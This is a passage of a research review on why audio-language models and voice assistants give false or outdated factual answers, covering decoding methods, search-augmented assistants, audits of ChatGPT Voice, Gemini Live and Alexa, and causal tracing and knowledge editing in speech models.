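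The weights *γ* and *δ* are usually 2 and 1. Suppose that, when asked about meows in the doorbell recording, the model scores "two" at 3.0 and "none" at 2.8, so it would answer "two". Without the recording, it scores "two" at 3.0 and "none" at 1.0. The adjusted scores are 2 × 3.0 − 3.0 = 3.0 for "two" and 2 × 2.8 − 1.0 = 4.6 for "none". The model now answers "none", because the recording made that answer more likely.

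This version, which removes the audio, is Audio-Aware Decoding. Hsu, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Object Hallucination in Large Audio-Language Models via Audio-Aware Decoding*, introduced it and reported gains for three LALMs, mainly on tests of whether a sound was present. The other three methods come from work on images or text:

| Method | Source of the second set of scores | Models with a lower overall rate, of 8 | Kimi-Audio, speech knowledge (35.4% before) | Qwen2.5-Omni, speech knowledge (18.1% before) |
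|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio-Aware Decoding | No audio | 8 | 17.9% | 20.1% |
| Visual Contrastive Decoding | Audio with added noise | 5 | 35.2% | 22.1% |
| Minimal Test-Time Intervention | An instruction to ignore the audio, added when the model is uncertain | 1 | 33.8% | 19.9% |
| Decoding by Contrasting Layers | An intermediate layer of the model | 4 | 33.9% | 24.4% |

Audio-Aware Decoding was clearly the best of the four methods. It halved Kimi-Audio's knowledge rate on speech and lowered the rate for every other model except Qwen2.5-Omni. All four methods raised Qwen2.5-Omni's rate.

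Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* that Qwen2.5-Omni gained the most on multiple-choice tests. Audio-Aware Decoding raised its average on one set of tasks from 70% to 83%, while two other LALMs gained less than 3 points. When they sorted the model's original errors by type, the two best methods corrected an average of 41% of the replies that falsely claimed there was no audio and 34% of the guesses and refusals, but only 19% of the wrong answers asserted without evidence.

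The two results may have the same explanation. Turning a refusal into a correct choice raises a multiple-choice score, but MISHAP-Bench usually counts a refusal as grounded already, so prompting the model to answer adds a risk of unsupported claims. Contrastive decoding also seems least effective against confident false claims, which matter most under this view.

It is also unclear whether Audio-Aware Decoding would help a voice assistant. In MISHAP-Bench, the misleading question is typed, so it remains when the method removes the audio, and the method can suppress the answer the question suggests. When the user asks aloud, removing the audio also removes the question. The scores computed without the audio would then not depend on the question, so subtracting them might do little to suppress an invented name.

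### Spotting false statements without evidence

The MISHAP-Bench judge needs a description of the clip and sometimes a web search. Screening answers would take less work if software could recognize a false statement from its wording or sound. *Lost in Speech* (Aristombayeva, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) tested such detectors on 12,013 news items in English, Russian and Kazakh. Some were original articles, and a language model had rewritten the others to include false or distorted details. The researchers voiced the items with text-to-speech software and transcribed the recordings. They gave the detectors no source article or other evidence.

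Text classifiers trained for the task did fairly well, but usually did worse on transcripts than on the original text. The scores here are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives altered and unaltered items equal weight. In Kazakh, where the transcripts had a word error rate of 34%, the ReMBERT classifier fell from 0.88 on the original text to 0.78 on transcripts. In English, with a word error rate of 7%, it fell from 0.86 to 0.82.

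Five models that can process audio did much worse without training for the task. Only Gemma-3n scored higher than it would have by always choosing the more common label, and only on transcripts. Three of the five also received the audio directly, but several gave nearly the same answer every time. Half of the recordings were longer than 96 seconds, and the models may not have processed them in full. The researchers therefore do not compare audio with transcripts, and the study does not show whether direct audio helps a model spot false statements.

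Even the trained classifiers were partly detecting machine style. Only the altered articles were machine-written, so a classifier could separate them from the human-written originals by style alone. Aristombayeva and colleagues tested this by having a language model rewrite truthful Russian articles without changing the facts. ReMBERT flagged 35% of the human-written versions as altered and all of the rewrites. For another classifier, mDeBERTa, the share rose from 22% to 59%. Both also flagged nearly all of a set of false stories written by people, so they had learned something about falsehood as well. But a LALM's answers are all machine-written, so a detector that reacts to machine style would flag many true ones.

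## The view that the whole assistant should be tested, search included

An assistant that searches the web before answering can name Janez Janša as Slovenia's prime minister even if its model's training data ended while Robert Golob held the office. The facts stored in the model then matter much less than whether the assistant searches, finds a current page and relays the information on it.

Arora and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, see reliance on fixed training data as a basic limitation of current speech-to-speech models, particularly for questions about current events. People who take this view would test an assistant with search switched on, as its users have it, because a benchmark without search measures only part of the product.

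### Assistants that look facts up

In April 2026, ChatGPT's earlier voice mode still gave its knowledge cutoff as April 2024, as the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted in a blog post. Willison thought many people did not realize how much older and weaker this model was than the best ones OpenAI offered. Without a web search, a model with that cutoff would name Rishi Sunak as the British prime minister, although Sunak left office in July 2024. The voice mode could search the web, but this helped only when it ran a search.

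In July 2026 OpenAI made GPT-Live the default voice model. When a question needs a web search or longer reasoning, GPT-Live passes it to a stronger background model, which at launch was GPT-5.5. GPT-Live keeps talking with the user while it waits, then brings the result into the conversation. OpenAI plans to replace the background model as it releases newer ones, which should keep that model's knowledge fairly recent without retraining the voice model.

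With this design, GPT-Live must still determine when to delegate. If it answers the Slovenia question itself, it does not use GPT-5.5's fresher knowledge or search results. Delegation also does not correct a misheard country name. A model that talks during a search could state the outdated answer before the new one arrives, so a test should score everything the user hears.

OpenAI reports strong gains over the earlier voice mode on BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find hard-to-locate information on the web. This is good evidence that delegation improves difficult searches, but weaker evidence about everyday questions, because a BrowseComp question clearly requires a search, while a question about a prime minister looks like one a model can answer from memory.

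In an email quoted in *Risky AI* (Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026), Amazon vice president Leila Rouhi named the Associated Press, Reuters, *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post*, *Forbes* and more than 200 local US newspapers as partners that inform Alexa+'s answers. Choosing the sources in advance should keep out many unreliable pages, but it does not keep out old ones. A Reuters article from May 2026 that calls Golob the prime minister was accurate when it appeared but is now outdated.

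### How search works when the question is spoken

An assistant has to decide whether to search, turn the recording into a query, and do both quickly enough to keep the conversation going.

Piryani and colleagues found that models are poor at judging how soon an answer is likely to change, which makes it hard for them to decide whether to search. Arora and colleagues' system searches for every question, so their results do not show how well a model makes that decision.

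The system works in two steps. The model first turns the recording *x* into the search query *q* with the highest probability *P*(*q* | *x*). It then uses both the recording and the search results *r* to generate a spoken answer *a* according to *P*(*a* | *x*, *r*). Because the model still has the recording in the second step, it could in principle detect that the results concern the wrong country, which a cascade could not do.

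Search makes the user wait longer. Qwen2.5-Omni began its answer after 1.3 seconds without search and after a median of 5.9 seconds with it. Of those 5.9 seconds, 0.6 went to writing the query, 2.8 to getting the results and 2.5 to starting an answer from them. In one case in ten the wait was 9 seconds or more, a long silence in a conversation.

Arora and colleagues shorten the wait by starting the search while the user is still speaking, a method they call Streaming RAG (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from retrieved text). They tried two versions:

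- In the fixed-interval version, the model writes a new query after each short stretch of speech and runs all the searches in parallel. Once the user stops, the software compares the results with those of the final query. It uses the earliest search that returned the same top five web pages and the same database entries. This needs no extra training and cut the time spent on searching by about 11%.
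- In the model-triggered version, the model learns to send a new query only when the latest words change what it should look for. A new query cancels the previous one, so only one search runs at a time. This cut the search time by 21% on synthetic speech.

On human recordings, the second version saved 53%, and the wait fell from 5.4 to 3.6 seconds. Part of that larger saving came from silence at the end of the recordings, which gave the system extra time to search.

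An early query can also be wrong. When a speaker asked "Who founded Rare Beauty in 2019?", the model searched for the founder of Red Bull after the first few words and did not search again. An unfinished question such as "Who is the prime minister of Slov–" is similarly ambiguous. The researchers reduced such errors by inserting a wrong earlier query into 10% of the training examples and teaching the model to replace it. Without this step, accuracy on written answers fell from 39.8% to 36.5%.

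### How much search improves spoken answers

The AudioCRAG results for synthetic speech show large gains from search, but much smaller ones when the model has to say the answer aloud.

| Model | Answer | No search | Search | Search, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Written | 15.0% | 39.6% | 39.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Spoken | 11.1% | 26.3% | 34.2% |
| Kimi-Audio | Written | 24.2% | 45.8% | not tested |
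| Kimi-Audio | Spoken | 16.7% | 21.8% | not tested |
| OpusLM | Written | 20.1% | 26.3% | 29.7% |
| OpusLM | Spoken | 18.4% | 0.0% | 23.6% |

With search, Qwen2.5-Omni answered 40% of the questions correctly in writing but only 26% aloud. When the researchers had it write its answer first and then read it out, the spoken score rose to 34%. Most of the remaining loss came from uncommon names, which the model mispronounced. OpusLM could not speak from retrieved text until the researchers trained it to. Kimi-Audio received much shorter extracts when it answered aloud, which probably accounts for some of the gap between its written and spoken scores.

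The accuracy gain that Arora and colleagues credit to Streaming RAG, from 11.1% to 34.2%, came from search and training. Search raised the score to 26%, and training the model to speak from search results added about 8 points. Streaming saved time but did not add accuracy. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34.9% when they trained it to search only after the user had finished speaking.

The gains held for human recordings, where Qwen2.5-Omni went from 13% to 27% with search and to 37% after training, though it still failed on more than three in five questions. These are small models from 2025 and the questions are hard, so an assistant that delegates to GPT-5.5 should do considerably better. The search tools were simulated, which makes the test repeatable but means it cannot show how often a live search would return an outdated page.

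### NewsGuard's audit of three voice assistants

Tests of finished products are rarer. In February 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources and tracks false claims, published an audit of ChatGPT Voice, Gemini Live and Alexa+. Blachez and colleagues took 20 false claims from the company's database, five each about health, US politics, global news and foreign disinformation. They put each claim to each assistant in three ways, which makes 60 prompts per assistant:

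- A neutral prompt asked whether the claim was true.
- A leading prompt assumed that it was true and asked why or how it had happened.
- A malign prompt asked for a script that presented the claim as fact, such as a radio news segment.

An assistant failed if it repeated the claim as true. It passed if it corrected the claim or declined to answer.

| Prompt | ChatGPT Voice | Gemini Live | Alexa+ |
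|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| Leading | 10% | 20% | 0% |
| Malign | 50% | 45% | 0% |
| All 60 | 22% (13) | 23% (14) | 0% (0) |

NewsGuard's article gives conflicting failure rates for the malign prompts. Its opening gives 45% for ChatGPT and 50% for Gemini, and its body gives the reverse. The body is right, since its figures match the reported totals and NewsGuard's chart, which appears in The Decoder's *ChatGPT and Gemini voice bots are easy to trick into spreading falsehoods*. ChatGPT's rates of 5%, 10% and 50% on 20 claims come to 1, 2 and 10 failures, which add up to the reported 13. A malign rate of 45% would bring the total to 12.

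Foreign disinformation caused the most failures. Gemini repeated it in response to 6 of 15 prompts and ChatGPT in response to 5. Gemini failed only once on health claims, and ChatGPT never did. Both produced a radio-style segment claiming that children of Ukrainian oligarchs had died in a fire at the Swiss resort of Crans-Montana, although there were no known Ukrainian victims. ChatGPT refused to make a segment calling the hepatitis B vaccine unsafe and explained why the claim was wrong.

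The headline rates of 22% and 23% are a poor measure of how reliable ordinary answers are, because most of the failures came from requests to write propaganda, which test whether the assistant refuses. The neutral prompts are closest to normal use, and on those each of the two assistants failed on one of the 20 claims. Alexa+ had no failures on these prompts, but with so few claims that result is not clearly better. An assistant that repeated a tenth of such claims would still have no failures in a set of 20 about one time in eight.

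Even the neutral prompts cover only falsehoods that fact-checkers have already debunked in articles a search can find. A question about who holds an office, by contrast, contains no false claim to reject. Because declining to answer counts as a pass, an assistant that never answered anything would also score 0%.

Access to accurate news may prevent false claims, and Blachez and colleagues present the results as evidence that it can, but the audit did not test this. They acknowledge that the three companies disclose too little to explain the differences, and Rouhi, in an email, also credited safeguards built throughout Alexa+. Isolating the effect of the news sources would require running the same assistant with and without them.

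### Earlier audits of Alexa

Earlier versions of Alexa are a reason for caution about that explanation. Star Tribune's *Amazon's Alexa has been claiming the 2020 election was stolen* describes answers that came from unvetted sources, although Amazon said that it worked with Reuters and other credible organizations during elections. Amazon called these errors rare and fixed them. Full Fact's *Amazon’s Alexa has been giving more incorrect answers attributed to fact checkers* (2024) reports that Alexa repeated false claims and attributed them to the fact-checkers who had debunked them. An assistant can give a false answer even from a reliable source if its software extracts the claim from an article and leaves out the verdict.

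The most systematic of the early audits dates from 2019. Dambanemuya and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Auditing the Information Quality of News-Related Queries on the Alexa Voice Assistant*, took the 20 top trending topics on Google each day for two weeks. They phrased each as four questions, such as "What happened to…?" and "What is new with…?", and used a synthetic voice to play them to an Echo Plus speaker in a quiet room. They then followed the 1,112 questions through each stage:

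| Stage | Questions remaining |
|---|---|
| Asked | 1,112 |
| Alexa responded | 1,024 |
| Alexa recognized the topic | 777 |
| The answer was relevant | 556 |
| The answer was relevant and up to date | 522 |

Alexa's relevant answers were 99.4% accurate, but only 47% of all the questions demonstrably received a relevant, current answer. Measuring only the accuracy of the relevant answers would have made Alexa look almost perfect. Alexa failed most often at recognizing the topic.

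Other answers were true but did not address the news. During the inquiry into President Trump, the researchers asked what was going on with "the impeachment", and Alexa read out a Wikipedia passage about impeachments since George Washington. When they asked about a killing at a Popeyes restaurant, it gave information about the cartoon character Popeye. Alexa did worst with the wording that most clearly asked for recent information. It gave a relevant answer to 62% of the recognized questions phrased as "What is new with…?", compared with 80% for "Can you tell me about…?"

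Alexa gave no source for 60% of its answers to recognized questions, and news organizations supplied only 1.4%. These figures no longer describe Amazon's product, but the method would still suit a voice assistant because it requires no access to the model and shows at which stage the assistant fails to handle a question.

### When search replaces a correct answer

Search can also make an answer worse. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which official guidance had changed. One is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule *Chevron*, a 40-year-old precedent that told courts to defer to government agencies. A model that retrieves a legal guide from 2020, which was correct at the time, may present the old rule as current law.

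The researchers first asked each question without any document. When a model answered correctly, they asked again with one outdated document and counted the answer as "poisoned" if it became wrong. With no instruction to trust the document, this happened to 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. When the prompt included an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with the model's stored knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%.

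Outdated documents can mislead stronger models too. GPT-5.5, the background model in GPT-Live at launch, answered at least 92% of the questions correctly from memory. In a stress test, it abandoned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers after being shown a single outdated document. Real searches usually return several pages, some of them current, so the rate in ordinary use should be much lower. The experiments also used typed questions rather than spoken ones.

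These results affect the case for search more for some models than for others. Suppose search returns an outdated page for one question in five and a current page for the rest. Suppose also that a current page always produces a correct answer, and an outdated page makes the model miss a third of the questions it would otherwise get right. A model that knows 60 answers out of 100 would lose 4 correct answers and gain 32, for a score of 88. A model that already knows 95 would lose about 6 and gain 4, so search would slightly lower its score. Models with old or limited knowledge, such as ChatGPT's earlier voice model, need search most.

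Giving a model the date is not enough. For 50 of the changes, Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same old document twice, once with the question dated before the change and once with it dated after. The models' answers changed only modestly. When the prompt also stated when the old guidance had stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and the larger Llama model in 47 or 50, depending on the format. A page that reads "Golob was prime minister until 4 June 2026" should work much better than an old profile with a date at the top, but old pages rarely include the date they stopped being true.

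Ranking search results partly by date reduced poisoning by 5 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate, but wrong dates could push outdated pages to the top.

### Chatbots that cite the web and are still out of date

Voting rules are a good test of whether search keeps answers current, because official sources publish them and they change between elections. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) covers seven chatbots and AI search tools before the US midterm elections. Their answers contained more than 1.5 million citations. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, show up on the wrong day or skip a required step.

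On these questions, one in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. Anthropic told NPR in November that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit behind the research said it had obtained comparable results on the web interface.

Gardner's 13.9% combines outdated answers with other errors. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) counts them separately for a set of general election questions in English, where 6% of the answers were outdated, 6% inaccurate and 16% incomplete or unclear. Outdated answers are not always easy to tell from other errors. Two answers from the model Muse Spark gave election day as 4 November 2026 instead of 3 November. The 2025 elections took place on 4 November, so the answers may have combined the old date with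 the new year.

A cited page may not support the answer. States United's *AI and Elections* describes a study for *The New York Times* in which Google's AI Overviews cited pages that did not back up their claims, with error rates of 37% to 56% depending on the model.

Answers also change from day to day. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact-checkers asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and assessed the answers to 22 of those questions by hand. Many answers were accurate, but some presented an old policy or figure as current, and a few changed materially between days. One round of testing could therefore miss an error or exaggerate it.

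None of these election and fact-checking studies used speech, but they show that web access alone does not keep answers current. A voice assistant that sends its questions to a similar system can pass on the same errors.

### What OpenAI tested before releasing GPT-Live

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) shows that a company can test a voice assistant as a whole. OpenAI ran its safety evaluations with delegation switched on, to match the product people use. Some prompts came from real voice conversations that users had agreed to share, and others were synthetic recordings of difficult cases. The evaluations covered subjects such as self-harm, sexual content and emotional reliance, but none measured factual accuracy.

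The launch announcement also includes a test of expert-level science, a test of telephone support tasks, and BrowseComp. None of these measures how often GPT-Live answers a short factual question falsely, how often it searches when the answer may have changed, or how often a search turns a correct answer into a wrong one. To find out, OpenAI could ask the same spoken questions with delegation on and off, then count how many answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

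## Where in the model a spoken fact is found or lost

When a LALM names the wrong prime minister in reply to a spoken question, its backbone may lack the right name, or the backbone may have the name but the spoken question may fail to elicit it. The text-model view predicts that most such errors come from missing facts, while the speech-input view predicts that most come from failures to retrieve facts the backbone has.

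Accuracy scores show that a fact got lost between the question and the answer, but not where. To find the place, researchers change the numbers inside a model while it processes a question and measure how the answer changes.

### Three runs of one question

Causal tracing measures how much each part of a model contributes to a correct answer. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced it for text models, and Chung and colleagues adapted it to speech. Billa's concept erasure removes information from a working model, whereas causal tracing damages the question and then repairs the model one piece at a time. For the recording "Metropolitan France's capital," it works as follows:

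1. In the clean run, the model processes the intact recording. The researchers save its hidden states at every layer and note the probability of "Paris".
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the part of the input that represents "Metropolitan France's", just before the audio encoder's first layer. The probability of "Paris" falls.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but put the saved clean states back at one point in the recording, in one layer and the four layers on either side of it. If the probability recovers, those layers carry something that the answer depends on.

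The indirect effect of a layer is the size of the recovery:

Indirect effect = *P*(Paris, restored) − *P*(Paris, corrupted)

Suppose "Paris" has a probability of 60% in the clean run and 10% in the corrupted run. If restoring the states around layer 28 raises it to 35%, the indirect effect of layer 28 is 25 percentage points. If restoring the states around layer 5 raises it only to 12%, the effect of layer 5 is 2 points. Researchers average these effects over many questions.

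### Finding a name in continuous sound

In a typed question, researchers know which tokens make up the subject's name, but in a recording they first have to work out when the speaker says it. Chung and colleagues did this with WhisperX, a program that matches a transcript to a recording and gives the start and end time of each word.

*Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* explains a similar procedure in detail. The researchers write digits and symbols out as words, and a speech recognition model estimates the probability of each letter in every short frame of sound. An algorithm then finds the most likely way to match the transcript's letters, in order, to the frames. If "Slovenia" runs from 1.2 to 1.8 seconds and the audio-language model uses 25 speech tokens per second, the name occupies roughly tokens 30 to 45.

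Errors in these boundaries can distort a trace. If the noise misses the first syllable, the model may still recognize the name. Noise that extends into the next word also damages the part of the question that specifies which fact the speaker wants. The researchers inspected the speech segments by hand to check their boundaries.

### A strong trace in one model and a weak one in another

Chung and colleagues traced Qwen2-Audio on 250 facts from Known-1000 and 100 from CounterFact, a dataset designed for testing edits. They voiced the prompts with Google's text-to-speech software. On CounterFact, layers 25 to 31 had the strongest effects in the audio encoder, and the first word of the subject's name mattered most.

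Chung and colleagues also traced the MLP (multilayer perceptron) and attention modules separately. The MLP modules, which process each input position on its own, had their largest effects in the middle layers of the backbone. The attention modules, which move information between positions, had smaller effects across many layers. They conclude that the audio encoder and the backbone jointly hold factual knowledge.

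SPIRIT-LM, which converts speech into tokens from a fixed set and processes them in the same sequence as text tokens using a Llama 2 backbone, gave a different result. The traces cover 754 prompts. With typed prompts, the trace was nearly identical to that of the original Llama 2, with strong effects at the subject's name, especially in the MLPs, and at the last token in the upper layers. With spoken prompts, the effects were much weaker and more diffuse. Training on speech had apparently left the mechanism for recalling facts from text prompts intact, but the model made little use of it for spoken questions.

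These results conflict less than they seem to. The SPIRIT-LM study traced only the language model, so it could not have found strong effects in an audio encoder. With spoken prompts, both studies also found some effect in the backbone around the subject's name.

The weak spoken trace may also exaggerate the difference between speech and text. Suppose a typed prompt gives "Rome" a probability of 60% in the clean run, 10% in the corrupted run and 35% in the restored run, while the spoken version gives 12%, 2% and 7%. The indirect effects are 25 and 5 points, so the spoken trace looks five times weaker, even though restoration recovers half of the lost probability in both cases. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) divides each effect by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs because that gap varies widely between models. The SPIRIT-LM study reports its effects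 without this correction.

A spoken name can also span a dozen or more tokens, so restoring any one of them may recover only part of the name. The SPIRIT-LM researchers say they cannot tell whether the weak transfer comes from noise in their experiment or from how the model maps speech tokens to text tokens.

Both studies kept only facts that the model got right, or nearly right, when the question was spoken. Their traces therefore show how the model retrieves a fact when asked aloud, but include no cases where it failed to do so.

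### Restoring a name or restoring a fact

Chung and colleagues treat the layers with the largest effects as places where the model stores the fact. The restored layers in the audio encoder may carry the country's name but no information about its capital, which would explain their effect more simply.

If noise makes the speech recognizer in a cascade write the wrong country, restoring the correct transcript will make the text model answer "Paris" again. The transcript therefore has a very large indirect effect, even though it contains only the question. Layers 25 to 31 of the audio encoder may play the same role, because they come shortly before the backbone and should represent the words clearly.

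Chen, Huang and Lee (2026), in *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models*, studied a different task, asking models about a speaker's gender, emotion or language, or about which animal was making a sound. They replaced the recording with silence and then restored the states of the text tokens in the backbone, one layer at a time. In Qwen2-Audio, this had almost no effect until the last third of the backbone, where it recovered much of the lost probability. The speaker's emotion is a property of the recording, so these layers cannot have stored it during training. A large effect at a layer can therefore mean only that information from the sound has arrived by that point.

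The effects in the backbone's MLPs are better evidence of recall because they match what researchers find in text models. Even in the MLPs, restoring a state may restore the name as well as the fact.

### How a rank-one edit works

If a layer stores a fact, changing its weights should change the answer. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) explains that ROME, the best-known method for making such changes, treats a weight matrix *W* as a memory that converts keys into values. In Chung and colleagues' version, the key *k* is a list of numbers that represents the subject and relation, and the value *Wk* leads the model to output "Paris".

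To make the model say "Lyon", the researchers search for a value *v* that produces "Lyon" and add a correction Δ to the matrix. For a single key, their formula simplifies to:

Δ = (*v* − *Wk*) *k*ᵀ / (*k*·*k* + λ)

Here *v* − *Wk* is the required change in the output, and λ limits the size of the correction. The edit is called rank-one because the correction is one column of numbers multiplied by one row.

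For another question with key *k*′, the output moves by (*k*·*k*′) / (*k*·*k* + λ) of the full shift. If λ is very small and a reworded question has a ratio of 0.9, its output moves by 90% of the shift, and the model will probably say "Lyon" there too. If a question about another country's capital has a ratio of 0.3, its output moves by 30%, which might be enough to make a correct answer wrong.

A spoken word covers several frames, so Chung and colleagues average the frames of the first or last word of the subject's name to get a single key.

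### What the edits achieved

The researchers tested the edits on 500 CounterFact items with three scores:

- The efficacy score is the share of edits after which the model prefers the new answer to the old one.
- The paraphrase score is the same share for reworded prompts.
- The neighbor score is the share of related facts about other subjects for which the model still prefers the original answer.

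The neighbor score matters because an edit can correct its target and still make many other answers wrong. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, ordinary fine-tuning changed the target answer every time in one text model but also made nearly 90% of the neighboring answers wrong.

| Part changed | Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbor | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 20.4 | 24.4 | 76.18 | 29.09 |
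| Audio encoder | Rank-one edit | 78.2 | 66.5 | 70.34 | 71.36 |
| Backbone | Rank-one edit | 79.7 | 56.3 | 60.64 | 64.10 |
| Both | Rank-one edit | 95.2 | 78.7 | 64.72 | 77.60 |
| Audio encoder | Fine-tuning | 97.2 | 45.9 | 59.86 | 61.50 |
| Backbone | Fine-tuning | 97.6 | 70.0 | 51.42 | 68.21 |

Chung and colleagues call the overall score a mean, and their figures match a harmonic mean, which drops sharply if any one of the three scores is low. Editing both the encoder and the backbone worked best. Editing the encoder scored 7 points higher than editing the backbone. The two changed the target answer about equally often, and the encoder's lead came from its scores on paraphrases and neighbors. In the backbone, plain fine-tuning scored higher overall than the rank-one edit.

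The efficacy score counts an edit as a success if the false answer is then more probable than the true one, even if the model is unlikely to say either. For example, an edit succeeds if the false answer "Lyon" has a probability of 3%, the true answer "Paris" 2% and some other word 40%. The false answer was already more probable in 20% of cases before any edit, probably in part because the researchers drew 300 of the 500 items at random, without checking that the model knew the facts.

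The paper's sample counts are also inconsistent. It reports that 100 CounterFact items passed the filter for tracing, but then describes the 500 editing items as "these 200 filtered items" plus 300 others, without explaining where the additional 100 filtered items came from.

### Whether a successful edit reveals where a fact is stored

An edit can change a fact through a layer that does not store it, so the success of the encoder edits does not prove that the encoder stores facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that they could change a text model's facts by editing weights outside the places that tracing had identified.

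Chung and colleagues argue that their traces helped them choose layers, but they report edits only for the three top-ranked layers in each setting. Even among these, the ranking predicted scores poorly. For backbone edits based on the last word of the subject's name, the top-ranked layer scored 56 and the third-ranked layer scored 64.

An encoder edit might work by changing the name that reaches the backbone, without changing any stored capital. For example, the edited encoder could make "Metropolitan France" resemble something the backbone associates with Lyon. The neighbor score would not reveal this, because it tests the same relation on other subjects. A better check would ask the edited model about a different relation for the same subject, such as which language people speak in Metropolitan France. If that answer changed too, the edit had probably altered the name.

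Typed questions provide another check because they bypass the audio encoder. After an edit to the encoder alone, the model would answer "Lyon" to a spoken question but still answer "Paris" to a typed one, so an outdated fact would be only partly corrected.

### From false targets to real updates

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* notes that the new answer in CounterFact is always false. Replacing Paris with Lyon is a convenient test because the model is unlikely to know the new answer already. It also resembles a real update in that the edit has to override an answer the training data supports. But nobody has shown that these editing methods can update facts that are actually outdated.

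Real updates also come in large numbers, so a developer who wanted to update every office whose holder had changed since the training cutoff would have to let the edits accumulate. In the rank-one tests, the researchers reset the weights after each edit, so every edit started from an undamaged model. They also tested a method that changes several layers at once, both with and without resetting. Without resetting, the overall score fell from 79 to 64 for the audio encoder, from 71 to 51 for the backbone and from 80 to 61 for both.

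Another problem is whether an edit carries over to connected facts. If an edit replaces Golob with Janša as prime minister, the answer to "Which party does Slovenia's prime minister belong to?" should change too. Chung and colleagues did not test this. In *SAKE*, Yang, Piao and colleagues (2026) tested something similar, but for knowledge of sounds, not facts about the world. For example, they edited a model to identify a frog's call as a dog's, then asked what the animal eats. The answer should have changed from insects to a mixed diet.

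Yang and colleagues tried eight methods on three LALMs, with 1,200 edits covering animal sounds and speakers' gender, emotion and language. The methods that change weights produced the new label at least 95% of the time, but the connected answers rarely changed to match. On Qwen2-Audio, seven of the eight methods got 24% to 29% of these answers right, where guessing would get 27.5%. The eighth, fine-tuning the connector between the encoder and the backbone, got 50%. When they applied ten edits in a row, most methods gradually lost the earlier ones, and some models began to produce repetitive or meaningless text.

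Knowledge of sounds may behave differently from knowledge about officeholders, so these figures only suggest a possible problem with the latter. They do show that a high success rate on the edited question is a poor predictor of success on the questions that depend on it.

### Facts that the model has but speech does not reach

The PopQA experiments provide better evidence about lost facts, because they test facts that the researchers had already taught the model in typed form. In a smaller experiment, Hsu and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen2.5-Omni on 1,000 typed facts and asked it about 201 of them aloud. It answered 22% correctly. When given Whisper's transcripts of the same recordings, the same model answered 69% correctly. For many of the questions, then, the model had learned the fact and the recording was clear enough for a speech recognizer to transcribe.

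Another of their tests comes close to showing what went wrong. Using 600 other questions, they calculated the average difference between the model's internal state after a typed question and its state after the spoken version. Adding that difference to the state for every spoken test question, without changing any weights, raised accuracy from 22% to 52%. Because this correction was the same for every question, it could not contain the answer to any particular one. So for at least 30% of the test questions, the model must already have had the fact and enough information about what the speaker was asking.

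The typed questions used a plain question-and-answer format, while the spoken ones used the model's standard audio format. Part of the difference between them could therefore come from the format, and the correction may not have fixed a problem with speech alone. All the recordings also used the same synthetic voice.

Misheard names are another possible cause, but their importance depends on the task. Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Speech LLM Reasoning*, replaced every name with a random string in the typed versions of the liar and truth-teller puzzles that cause most of Qwen2.5-Omni's loss on BBH. The model's accuracy fell by only 3.6 points, so misheard names could explain little of that loss. The result does not carry over to factual questions, where the answer depends on the name itself.

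### An experiment to separate hearing from storage

Researchers could test whether the audio encoder stores facts or only carries the spoken name by tracing facts that the encoder cannot have learned. They would invent some facts and teach them to a LALM through typed text alone, keeping the encoder's weights frozen. Then they would ask about the facts aloud and trace the questions that the model answered correctly. If the late encoder layers still had large effects, those layers would have to be carrying the name, because they never learned the facts. If the effects were large for older facts and small for the invented ones, it would be more plausible that the encoder stores facts.

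Hsu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Omni on 4,000 typed questions about 200 fictional authors. The model gave exactly the right answer to 10% of the 800 spoken test questions, so there are already about 80 correct answers to trace. A new set of questions with one-word answers would probably produce more.

The failures need a different test, which starts by checking what the model heard. Sternberg and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify the current word from a speech model's internal states. In their main model, the correct word was among the ten most likely at some layer for 88% of the words. Using the logit lens, they also found errors, such as "line" for "lime", and partial words, such as "pack" at the start of "Pakistan". With a classifier like this, researchers could sort wrong spoken answers as follows:

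| Typed answer | Name found in the model's state after the spoken question | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | The backbone lacks the fact or cannot recall it |
| Correct | Wrong | The model misheard the name |
| Correct | Correct | Speech does not bring out the fact |

Sternberg and colleagues point out that a classifier may find a name that the model does not use. For the cases in the last row, researchers could therefore replace the internal states for the spoken name with those for the typed name. If the answer became correct, the problem would be in how the model represents the spoken name. If it stayed wrong, the model would be losing the fact at a later step.

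The experiment would need typed and spoken questions in the same format, and the recordings should include several human voices. It should also cover more than one current LALM, because Qwen2-Audio and SPIRIT-LM are both old. Hsu and colleagues measured Qwen2-Audio layer by layer and found a weak match between speech and text inside the model, which may make it a poor guide to other designs.

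## Whether synthetic test questions predict results on real speech

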